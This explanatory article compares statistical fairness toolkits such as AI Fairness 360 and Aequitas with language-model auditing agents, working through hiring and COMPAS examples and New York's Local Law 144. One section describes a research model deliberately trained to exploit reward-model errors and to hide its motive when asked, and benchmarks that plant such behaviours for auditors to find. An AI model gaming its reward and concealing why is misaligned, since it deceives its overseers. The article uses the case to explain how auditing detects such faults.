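# Automated fairness testing toolkits and language-model auditing agents compared

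## Two kinds of automated audit

An audit of an AI model is a systematic check of how the model behaves. Two kinds of software can automate much of this check. A fairness toolkit computes predefined statistics from a model's decisions so that users can compare how the model treats groups of people, such as men and women. Some toolkits also adjust the data or the model to improve those statistics. An auditing agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that plans and carries out an investigation of another model with the help of tools. In both cases, the model being audited is called the target.

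The main difference is that a fairness toolkit measures a property the user names, whereas an auditing agent has to find out what, if anything, is wrong without being given a property to measure.

### Classifiers and their errors

Fairness toolkits deal mostly with classifiers. A classifier uses recorded facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and credit history, to predict something unknown, such as whether the applicant will repay. Usually it first computes a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold then turns the score into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms but fewer correct detections, so the right setting depends on whether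 a false alarm or a missed detection does more harm.

To tell a right decision from a wrong one, an auditor needs the label, which is the recorded outcome against which a prediction is checked. Take an imagined company whose model scores job applications and invites everyone above a threshold to an interview. As a trial, the company interviews all 200 applicants whatever their score, and a panel records who was suitable. The panel's record is the label. (Outside a trial the company would rarely learn how the rejected applicants would have done.) Setting decisions against labels gives four cells, which together make up a confusion matrix:

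| | Panel found the applicant suitable | Panel found the applicant unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Model invites | True positive: 40 men, 30 women | False positive: 10 men, 5 women |
| Model rejects | False negative: 10 men, 20 women | True negative: 40 men, 45 women |

The panel found 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women suitable. The model invites 50 men and 35 women. It rejects twice as many suitable women as suitable men, but it also invites fewer unsuitable women than unsuitable men. Someone has to decide which of these differences counts as unfair, because the matrix alone doesn't determine this.

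Sex is the protected attribute in this example, the characteristic an auditor uses to group people for a fairness test. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, give race, gender, caste and religion as examples and stress that the choice depends on the application. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that deleting the column for sex before training does not ensure fairness, because many other features correlate slightly with sex. Visits to a particular website may be a very weak clue, but a classifier can combine the many weak clues in a browsing history to recover the deleted attribute with fair accuracy. An auditor therefore needs the protected attribute even when the model never had it as an input.

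### Language models and hidden objectives

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to fit the model to a task or change its behavior. When the finished model processes a text, its units take on numerical values called activations. Black-box auditing tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also read or change the activations.

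*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. A language-model agent does this in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, separate software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For an auditing agent, one tool might send a message to the target and another might search the target's training data.

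A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. The standard example comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), for which researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built such a model. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores their answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude model on documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

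The resulting model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. This is the evidence that it had learned an objective rather than a set of separate habits, since the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that each would earn a high score. Further training then stopped it from disclosing why it behaved this way. When a user asked why a sushi recipe contained chocolate, it gave a vague reply about depth of flavour. Each answer on its own looks odd at worst, so a check on whether answers look acceptable can miss this kind of fault.

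### One hiring model, two questions

Suppose the imagined hiring model is a fine-tuned language model that reads applications and returns a score, so both methods apply to it.

The company might use a fairness toolkit to check whether the model invites women about as often as men. The toolkit divides the women's rate, 35 per cent, by the men's, 50 per cent, and gets 0.70. This ratio of one group's value on a statistic to the reference group's value is called a disparity. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) lets the user set the range of disparities that counts as fair. Under the common "80% rule", the range is 0.8 to 1.25, so the hiring model fails. The toolkit can detect this failure without a theory of what went wrong, but it doesn't explain the cause.

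An auditing agent addresses a much more open-ended question, which is whether the model does anything its developers did not intend. Suppose the fine-tuning data came from a software supplier and taught the model to favour applicants who praise the supplier's products. The company's table of decisions has no column for praise, so no statistic computed from the table would identify this preference. An agent could send the model invented applications, notice a strange score, change one sentence at a time until the score moved, and record what it found.

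The agent could also fail to find anything. It could easily overlook the gap between men and women, because that gap is a difference in rates. If the agent tried ten typical applications from each sex, it would get an average of 3.5 invitations for women and 5 for men, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The toolkit doesn't have this problem with either 200 rows or 200,000.

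| | Fairness toolkit | Auditing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A table with a row for each person: the decision or score, the protected attributes and, for statistics about errors, the label | Access to the target, at least by chat, and sometimes to its activations and training data |
| What comes out | A value for each group, the disparities, and a pass or fail | A written finding about the target's behaviour or goal |
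| What counts as correct | The result of the chosen formula on that table | The fault that researchers planted, if they planted one |

The last row needs the most explanation. A toolkit's results are correct if its arithmetic is correct, and two people who give it the same table and settings will get the same numbers. But people choose the settings. In AI Fairness 360, the user specifies which columns hold the labels and protected attributes, which group counts as privileged and which outcome counts as favourable. The user also chooses the statistic, and the field has not agreed on which one to use. Bellamy and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no model can satisfy all definitions at once. They trace the field's best-known dispute to this lack of agreement. The news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe disagreed about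 software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend because they disagreed about which statistic was the right one. A toolkit can therefore calculate every figure correctly without resolving a dispute about fairness.

An auditing agent faces a different difficulty, which is that nobody knows in advance what, if anything, is wrong with an ordinary model, so the agent's report can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers get round this with auditing games, in which auditors try to find a fault that others have deliberately trained into a model. In Anthropic's first game, four teams of people investigated the chocolate-recommending model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 errors. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data.

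Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned the game into a benchmark for agents, with 56 models that each carry one of 14 planted behaviours. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then submits ten predictions. Another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. This marking is lenient because there is no penalty for nine wrong guesses, whereas a company that received ten different diagnoses of its hiring model would still have to work out which to believe. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tools because results vary considerably between runs. Researchers plant the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours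 would help as much with natural ones.

### Tests that search by a fixed rule

Some fairness software does not fit neatly into either kind. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a program that generates its own test cases from a tester's description of valid inputs. For a loan program, Themis would generate applicants, change only the race of each one, and check whether the decision changes. It needs no labels, because it only checks whether the two decisions match.

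Like an auditing agent, an automated fairness test of this type searches for cases nobody has supplied. But the rule for what counts as discrimination is fixed before the search begins, as it is in a toolkit. Such a test could find an applicant whose rejection by the hiring model depends on sex. It would miss the model's preference for people who praise the supplier unless a tester had already listed praise as a characteristic to vary.

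A later survey, also titled *Fairness Testing* (2022), describes a test generator named Aequitas that Udeshi and colleagues introduced. It is a different program from the Aequitas toolkit of Saleiro and colleagues.

### Origins

The fairness tools appeared between 2016 and 2018. In their survey of the field, Bellamy and colleagues list FairML from 2016 and FairTest, Fairness Measures and Themis from 2017, most of which detected bias but did not reduce it. The University of Chicago released the Aequitas toolkit in May 2018, with a web version for policymakers who do not write code. IBM released AI Fairness 360 that autumn, with more than 71 statistics for detecting bias and nine algorithms for reducing it. These tools all predate the chatbots that auditing agents now examine, and they typically tested programs that made one yes-or-no decision about each person.

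Alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has the goals and behaviour its developers intended, began with Anthropic's auditing game in March 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, points out that audits take up a lot of researchers' time and that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer. An agent can restart from the same state any number of times. For these reasons, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents. It then used automated auditing in its published assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing Petri, an open-source tool.

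Other groups have since extended the approach. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes some agents that choose which white-box tools to use and others that rely only on the target's behaviour. Standards have developed more slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls AI auditing a developing but immature field, with open questions about how auditors should scope, perform and report their work.

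## How AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas reach a verdict

AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas follow nearly the same steps, which a person could do by hand for a small table. The user makes a choice at almost every step, and on real data these choices can turn a pass into a fail.

### From a table to a verdict

The user first loads the table and chooses the settings. For AI Fairness 360, Bellamy and colleagues define a favourable outcome as one that gives the person an advantage, such as getting a loan, and a privileged group as one that has historically had a systematic advantage. Aequitas instead uses a reference group, which can be a historically favoured group, the largest group, or the group with the lowest value on the statistic in question.

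Both toolkits then count the cases in each of the four cells of the confusion matrix, separately for each group, and convert the counts into rates. To compare the groups, AI Fairness 360 mostly subtracts one rate from the other, while Aequitas divides one by the other.

The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. In Aequitas, the user sets a number, tau, between 0 and 1, and a disparity counts as fair if it lies between tau and 1/tau. A tau of 0.8 gives the 80% rule. Because the upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower one, the verdict doesn't change if the two groups swap places in the fraction. The AI Fairness 360 library reports a value alongside its ideal value and leaves the user to decide how far from the ideal is too far, although IBM's web demonstration colours a range of values as fair.

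### Four measures in AI Fairness 360

Bellamy and colleagues used four measures in their experiments. The right-hand column below shows these measures applied to the imagined hiring model. The model invited 40 of 50 suitable men, 30 of 50 suitable women, 10 unsuitable men and 5 unsuitable women.

| Measure | Definition | Ideal value | Hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Unprivileged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the privileged group's | 0 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
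| Disparate impact | The same two rates, divided | 1 | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Difference in true positive rates (here, the share of suitable applicants invited) | 0 | 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 |
| Average odds difference | Mean of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates | 0 | (−0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.15 |

A negative difference, or a ratio below 1, means that the privileged group benefits more.

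Statistical parity difference and disparate impact need only one set of outcomes, so a user can also compute them from the training data before any model exists. Bellamy and colleagues do this with US census records, where the favourable label is an income above $50,000. The statistical parity difference between women and men is −0.1974, so the share of high earners is about 20 percentage points lower among women. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would reproduce the gap.

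Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in average odds difference. If a model invites suitable women 20 percentage points less often than suitable men, but unsuitable women 20 percentage points more often than unsuitable men, the measure is 0, although the model is much worse at judging women. AI Fairness 360 also offers a version that averages the absolute values of the gaps, which avoids this problem.

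### The COMPAS data in Aequitas

COMPAS, the Northpointe software at the centre of the dispute with ProPublica, scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Courts use the score to guide decisions such as bail. The Aequitas documentation uses ProPublica's published data on 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, as a worked example. It merges medium and high scores into one category, called "high risk" below. The label records whether a person was arrested again within two years, which is not quite the same as whether they committed another crime.

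| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended (true positive) | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, did not reoffend (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend (true negative) | 990 | 1,139 |

A "positive" here is bad for the defendant, unlike in the hiring example. Aequitas calculates four error rates from the counts, then divides each rate for Black defendants by the same rate for white defendants, the reference group.

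| Statistic | What it measures | Black | White | Disparity | Verdict at tau = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Of those who did not reoffend, the share rated high risk | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 | Fail |
| False negative rate | Of those who reoffended, the share rated low risk | 0.280 | 0.477 | 0.59 | Fail |
| False discovery rate | Of those rated high risk, the share who did not reoffend | 0.370 | 0.409 | 0.91 | Pass |
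| False omission rate | Of those rated low risk, the share who reoffended | 0.350 | 0.288 | 1.21 | Pass |

Both failed tests reflect errors that disadvantaged Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica objected to this disparity. The passed tests support Northpointe's reply that a high-risk rating is about equally reliable for both groups.

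Aequitas also combines the verdicts. A group has "supervised fairness" only if it passes on all four error rates, and Hispanic defendants are the only racial group besides the reference group that does. The overall verdict on COMPAS is therefore "False". This verdict omits the split between the two pairs of statistics, which is the most informative part of the audit.

Some verdicts depend on details that have little to do with fairness. When Aequitas compares women with men in the same data, the false discovery rate is 49 per cent for women and 36 per cent for men, a disparity of 1.34, which fails. Precision, the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, is 1 minus the false discovery rate. It is 51 per cent for women and 64 per cent for men, a disparity of 0.81, which passes. The two statistics carry identical information but get opposite verdicts because the disparity is a ratio, and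 a gap of 12 points is a larger fraction of a small number than of a large one. A difference in rates, the form AI Fairness 360 mostly uses, would be 12 points for either statistic.

The choice of reference group can matter as much. With Hispanic defendants as the reference, the false positive disparity for Black defendants rises from 1.91 to 2.09, and none of the four verdicts changes. But if the user chooses the group with the lowest value, the reference for false discoveries becomes the 32 Asian defendants in the data. Only eight of them had a high-risk rating, so the reference rate is based on eight people, two of whom did not reoffend. The false discovery disparity for Black defendants then rises from 0.91 to 1.48, which changes the verdict from pass to fail.

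### The same table in AI Fairness 360

In AI Fairness 360, the user specifies the favourable outcome, which for a defendant is a low-risk rating. COMPAS rated 1,522 of 3,696 Black defendants (41 per cent) and 1,600 of 2,454 white defendants (65 per cent) as low-risk. The disparate impact (the Black rate divided by the white rate) is therefore 0.63, and the statistical parity difference (the Black rate minus the white rate) is −0.24.

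For the other two measures, a true positive is now a person who received a low-risk rating and did not reoffend. The true positive rate is 55 per cent for Black defendants and 77 per cent for white defendants, which gives an equal opportunity difference of −0.21. A false positive is a reoffender who received a low-risk rating, and the difference in false positive rates is −0.20. The average odds difference is −0.21.

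White defendants fare better on all four measures, and none of the four involves precision or the false omission rate, the statistics on which COMPAS does well. A user who computed only these four would therefore see no conflict. The toolkit can calculate the other two as well, but the user has to know to ask for them.

The two toolkits also define statistical parity differently. AI Fairness 360 compares the share of each group that gets an outcome, while Aequitas compares each group's share of everyone selected. By the Aequitas definition, the disparity is 2.55, because 2,174 Black defendants have high-risk ratings compared with 854 white defendants, partly because the data contain more Black defendants. The Aequitas equivalent of the AI Fairness 360 measure is "impact parity", which gives a disparity of 1.69.

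AI Fairness 360 compares one privileged group with one unprivileged group, so a user with six racial categories has to merge or drop some. Bellamy and colleagues put everyone who was not white into one group in their COMPAS experiments. Merging the groups this way in the Aequitas table raises disparate impact from 0.63 to 0.74, because the other non-white groups received low-risk ratings more often than Black defendants did.

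### Why the verdicts conflict

It would be natural to suspect that COMPAS fails half the tests because its designers balanced the wrong errors, and that a better model would pass them all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this is not possible in general. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any confusion matrix:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

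Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

The identity follows from counting. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who did not reoffend. Multiplying the number of reoffenders by (1 − FNR) gives the number of true positives, and multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false positives per true positive, gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of people who did not reoffend then gives the right-hand side, because the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders is p/(1 − p).

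The COMPAS counts fit, as they must:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |
| Black divided by white | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

The bottom row breaks the false positive disparity into three factors. The largest is the difference in base rates, which are 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. This difference alone would produce a disparity of 1.63. COMPAS also flags a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which multiplies the disparity by 1.38, and its precision is slightly higher for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85.

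If a new model had equal precision and equal false negative rates for the two groups, the second and third columns would cancel and the false positive disparity would be 1.63, which still fails. If a more accurate model instead lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to 0.235 without missing any more reoffenders, its precision for them would rise to about 76 per cent, against 59 per cent for white defendants. It would then fail on false discovery, and white defendants could fairly object that their high-risk ratings were wrong much more often.

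The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It can also disappear in practice when the base rates are close, because Aequitas allows some disparity. With base rates of 45 and 40 per cent, a model with equal precision and equal false negative rates would have a false positive disparity of 1.23, which passes at tau = 0.8. In the imagined hiring data, the panel found half of each sex suitable, so a better model could treat men and women equally on every measure.

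Chouldechova found that large gaps in COMPAS's error rates remained when the cut-off for high risk was raised to a score of 7. Some critics had argued that this cut-off was more suitable than ProPublica's, which they considered too low.

The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants then exceeds the average for white defendants by the gap in false positive rates, 0.214, times the difference between the two penalties. If that difference is 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months more on average. The identity explains the extra months, but whether a court may impose them is an ethical question.

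### The fairness tree

People who tried Aequitas before its release complained that it offered many metrics but no guidance on which one suited their problem. Saleiro and colleagues responded with a "fairness tree", a chart of questions that leads from a model's purpose to a metric.

The main question is whether the action that follows a positive prediction helps or hurts the person. If it hurts, as detention does, the concern is people the model wrongly flags, so the tree leads to metrics about false positives. If it helps, as a food subsidy does, the concern is people the model misses, so the tree leads to metrics about false negatives. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, explains how to narrow the choice further by deciding whose position matters. For a punitive measure, the false discovery rate describes the risk of error among people who are in jail,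 while the false positive rate describes the risk for innocent people.

Their example shows how much these measures can differ. Group A has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are in jail. Ten of those prisoners are innocent, and everyone outside jail is guilty. Group B has 3,000 people, of whom 300 are in jail. Thirty of those prisoners are innocent, and so is everyone outside jail. In both groups, 10 per cent of prisoners are innocent. But all the innocent people in group A are in jail, compared with about 1 per cent of those in group B.

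The Aequitas fairness tree helps rule out metrics, but it doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute. Detention is punitive, and the punitive branch includes both the false discovery rate, on which COMPAS passes, and the false positive rate, on which it fails. ProPublica and Northpointe could each follow the tree and keep their position. Bail decisions are also hard to classify as help or harm, since releasing someone who then commits a crime can also harm people.

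### An audit of a city's recidivism model

Saleiro and colleagues applied the tree to a model they had built for a large US city. The city wanted to offer preventive services to 150 of the roughly 400,000 people who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system, choosing those most likely to return to it within six months. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 73 per cent did return, compared with 43 per cent of those chosen by the city's existing rule and 4.4 per cent of people picked at random.

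Because the services help people, the researchers followed the fairness tree to metrics based on false negatives. They rejected the false negative rate because a program with 150 places must miss nearly everyone who will return. Instead, they used the false omission rate, the share of people left out who did return. They found no unfairness between men and women, but the rate was 5.6 per cent for African Americans and 3.5 per cent for white people, a disparity ratio of 1.6. The ratio was 1.3 for Hispanic people, and 2 for adults aged 18 to 25 relative to those aged 36 to 55. The researchers concluded that the model had some bias, though less than the existing rule.

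The choice of metric undermines this conclusion. Rodolfa and colleagues point out in the later chapter that when a program reaches only a small fraction of those in need, each group's false omission rate approaches its base rate, and no model can equalize it across groups. In the city's data, African Americans made up 33 per cent of the 150 people selected, and those selected were 0.055 per cent of all African Americans, which implies a group of about 90,000. If the city had given all 150 places to African Americans who were going to return, their false omission rate would have fallen only from 5.6 to about 5.5 per cent. The disparity of 1.6 therefore reflects almost entirely the groups' base rates, and the false omission rate is of very little use for judging whether the model is fairer than the rule it would replace.

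Rodolfa and colleagues recommend comparing recall in such cases, meaning the share of people in need whom the program reaches. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate, the metric they had set aside, so the two contain the same information, but their ratios between groups can differ greatly. If a program reaches 2 per cent of the people in need in one group and 1 per cent in another, the ratio of recalls is 2, while the false negative rates are 98 and 99 per cent and their ratio is close to 1.

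### Changing the data, the model or the decisions

The algorithms in AI Fairness 360 that reduce disparities act in three places, and the user chooses among them based mainly on what they can change.

Pre-processing algorithms change the training data. The simplest, reweighing, weights each combination of group and label so that rare combinations, such as women with high incomes in the census data, count for more in training. In the weighted data, the favourable label is equally common in both groups. Bellamy and colleagues report that this changed the statistical parity difference in held-out census data from −0.2021 to −0.0119. In the imagined hiring data, the panel found equal shares of men and women suitable, so every weight would be 1 and reweighing would change nothing; the disparity there comes from the model's errors.

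In-processing changes how the model learns. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model learns to infer the protected attribute from the classifier's predictions, and training rewards the classifier for accurate predictions that make the attribute hard to infer.

Post-processing changes only the decisions, so it works even on a model that the user can't retrain. For cases close to the threshold, where predictions are least certain, reject option classification gives the favourable outcome to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to the privileged group.

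Bellamy and colleagues compared the algorithms on census, credit and COMPAS data, using 25 random splits of each dataset. On the census data with race as the protected attribute, reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification improved fairness considerably but reduced accuracy significantly. The two post-processing methods that aim to equalise error rates did not significantly change fairness or accuracy. Improvements on the COMPAS data were more mixed. The fairness measures varied much more between splits than accuracy did, especially on the credit data, which has only 1,000 records. A single before-and-after comparison on a small dataset could therefore easily mislead.

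Sometimes changing how people use the scores is enough. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a project in which false discovery rates differed widely by age and race among the top 150 people but not among the top 1,000, where precision was only slightly lower. A program could therefore draw its 150 participants at random from the top 1,000.

Aequitas originally measured disparities without reducing them. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a release that can do both. It supports 15 methods, counting ordinary classifiers as well as algorithms from all three categories. It also automates the experiments: it splits the data, tries many settings for each method, and plots every resulting model by accuracy and fairness to show the trade-off between them. Jesus and colleagues name AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn as the two most popular packages, but criticise them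 for leaving these tasks to the user and for inconsistencies between methods that should be interchangeable. Aequitas Flow still deals mainly with tables and yes-or-no decisions. Unlike the other two packages, it doesn't handle models that predict a quantity, such as a salary.

### Local Law 144

New York City tells auditors which metric to use. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary is public. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the required calculation. The auditor finds the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the share in the most selected group to get the impact ratio. This is the same calculation as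 disparate impact, except that the reference is always the group with the highest rate, so the ratio should never exceed 1.

US employment regulators have long compared such ratios with 0.8 under their four-fifths rule, which generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, calls this a rule of thumb, and it isn't the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 adopts the ratio but sets no pass mark, so the imagined company could publish its model's impact ratio of 0.70 and keep using the model. City guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

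The impact ratio needs no labels, which makes audits easier, but it does not measure errors. A tool that chose men on merit and the same share of women at random would have a perfect ratio of 1. For tools that give scores, auditors must count the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If half the men and half the women score above the median but men have all the highest scores, the ratio is again 1, even though an employer who interviews only the top tenth would interview no women.

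Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports, up to early November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of latitude to decide whether it applies to their tools. The law requires a yearly audit, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

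In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The true figure could be higher or lower, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio is exactly 0.8. If it also rejected ten applicants of unknown sex, and all ten were women, the ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for every group and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely. When they instead assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

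Some audits provided no information about hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and at least one auditor generated the scores at random. An audit of random scores will usually find little disparity, however the tool treats real applicants.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city department responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective". The problems included poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may be getting stronger. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), told clients in November 2026 to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, citing a new commissioner and more funding and staff.

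Other laws may pose a greater risk to employers. A New York State amendment of December 2025 allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effect, even without intent to discriminate. Illinois has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports. The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on effect alone, and the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring the same year. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes, however, that federal discrimination law still applies to automated decisions. A New York employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.70 and changes nothing complies with Local Law 144 but gives rejected applicants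 evidence for a claim under state law.

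## How automated tests search for discriminatory inputs

AI Fairness 360 and the Aequitas toolkit start from a table of people whom the target has already scored. A test generator instead invents applicants and runs the target on them. Most generators use a flip test, which changes only an applicant's protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the applicant is a discriminatory input. The survey *Fairness Testing* points out that real data rarely contain two people who differ only in race or sex, so the generators have to invent them.

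### Random flips in Themis

Themis needs a schema that lists every attribute the target accepts and the values each can take. It invents each applicant by choosing random values for every attribute except the protected one. It then runs the target once for each value of the protected attribute and records whether any of the decisions differ. The causal discrimination score is the share of applicants for whom the decision changes. Themis also computes a group discrimination score, which is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. It keeps generating applicants until the margin of error is as small as the user asked for.

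Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, demonstrate the tool on a small loan program with the following rules:

| Income | Green or orange applicants | Applicants of other races |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | Deny | Approve |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | Approve | Deny |
| Over $100,000 | Approve | Approve |

If the three income brackets are equally common, the program approves two-thirds of applicants of every race, so the group score for race is 0. But race changes the decision in two of the three brackets, which gives a causal score of 67 per cent. Themis estimated 66.9 per cent from its random sample. A toolkit that compared only approval rates would not detect this effect of race.

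In their main evaluation, Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 trained models from eight systems. Twelve of the models came from four systems that used published methods for avoiding discrimination, and the other eight came from four ordinary classifiers. The models predicted either income from US census records or creditworthiness from German credit records.

One decision tree, trained to treat men and women equally, had a gap of only 0.52 percentage points between them. But changing an applicant's sex changed its decision for 11.3 per cent of inputs, and changing race changed it for 38.4 per cent. For an ordinary decision tree trained on the same data, both figures were below 0.1 per cent. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that training a model to be fair on one attribute may create discrimination on another. This doesn't always happen: for another tree designed for fairness, both figures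 were below 0.3 per cent.

In their abstract, Galhotra and colleagues attribute the best-known figure from this evaluation to the wrong kind of model. They write that methods for removing discrimination sometimes discriminate against as much as 98 per cent of an input subdomain (a part of the space of possible inputs), but in their detailed results the 98.1 per cent score is for the ordinary decision tree, with country and race varied together. The highest score they list for a model designed to be fair is 77.2 per cent, with sex, marital status and race varied together.

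Scores for several attributes at once are also easy to misread. An input counts as discriminatory if any combination of values for the listed attributes changes the decision, so adding an attribute can raise the score but never lower it. For the tree that reached 77.2 per cent, the score was 11.2 per cent for sex alone and 52.5 per cent for sex and race. If the score for race alone exceeds the user's threshold, the score for race and age must exceed it too, so Themis can skip that test. This cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average.

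All these scores are shares of possible inputs, many of which don't describe anyone who exists. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, give the example of a loan to a 10-year-old and argue that such cases can misrepresent how fair a model is in practice. Their generator draws applicants from a neural network trained to imitate the real data.

### The other Aequitas

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced a test generator called Aequitas. It is unrelated to the Aequitas toolkit, so "Aequitas results" in a paper could refer to either.

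The generator improves on random testing by searching in two stages. The global search picks inputs at random and applies the flip test to each. An input counts as a hit if the target's outputs differ by more than a threshold the user sets. The local search then starts from each hit, changes one of the other attributes by one unit, and repeats the flip test. The next change starts from the altered input, so the search gradually moves through the area around the original hit.

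There are three ways of choosing the next change:

- **Random:** every attribute is equally likely, and so are an increase and a decrease.
- **Semi-directed:** the attribute is still random, but the generator learns the direction. If reducing working hours produces a hit, or increasing them produces a miss, a reduction becomes slightly more likely the next time working hours come up.
- **Fully directed:** the generator also learns which attributes to change. With ten attributes, each starts with a probability of 0.1. A hit after a change in working hours adds 0.001 to that attribute's probability, and the generator then rescales all ten so that they add up to 1.

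The user chooses the size of these adjustments. Udeshi and colleagues warn that the search may never explore some discriminatory regions if the adjustments are too large, and that it behaves much like the random version if they are too small.

### Why the search stays close to each hit

The local search assumes that the target treats similar applicants alike. Suppose the imagined hiring model invites anyone who scores above 0.5, and gives 0.475 to a woman and 0.525 to a man with the same application. Each extra year of experience adds 0.01 to both scores. With one more year, the scores are 0.485 and 0.535, so switching the applicant's gender still changes the decision. The same is true with two years more or less. With three more years the model invites both applicants, and with three fewer it rejects both.

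The hits therefore form a band around the decision threshold, and finding one helps locate others. If the model's scores jumped unpredictably from one applicant to the next, the local search would do no better than chance. Udeshi and colleagues consider stability a reasonable assumption for models that people intend to use. The assumption is weaker for attributes such as occupation, because the model receives each category as a code number and neighbouring codes need not represent similar jobs.

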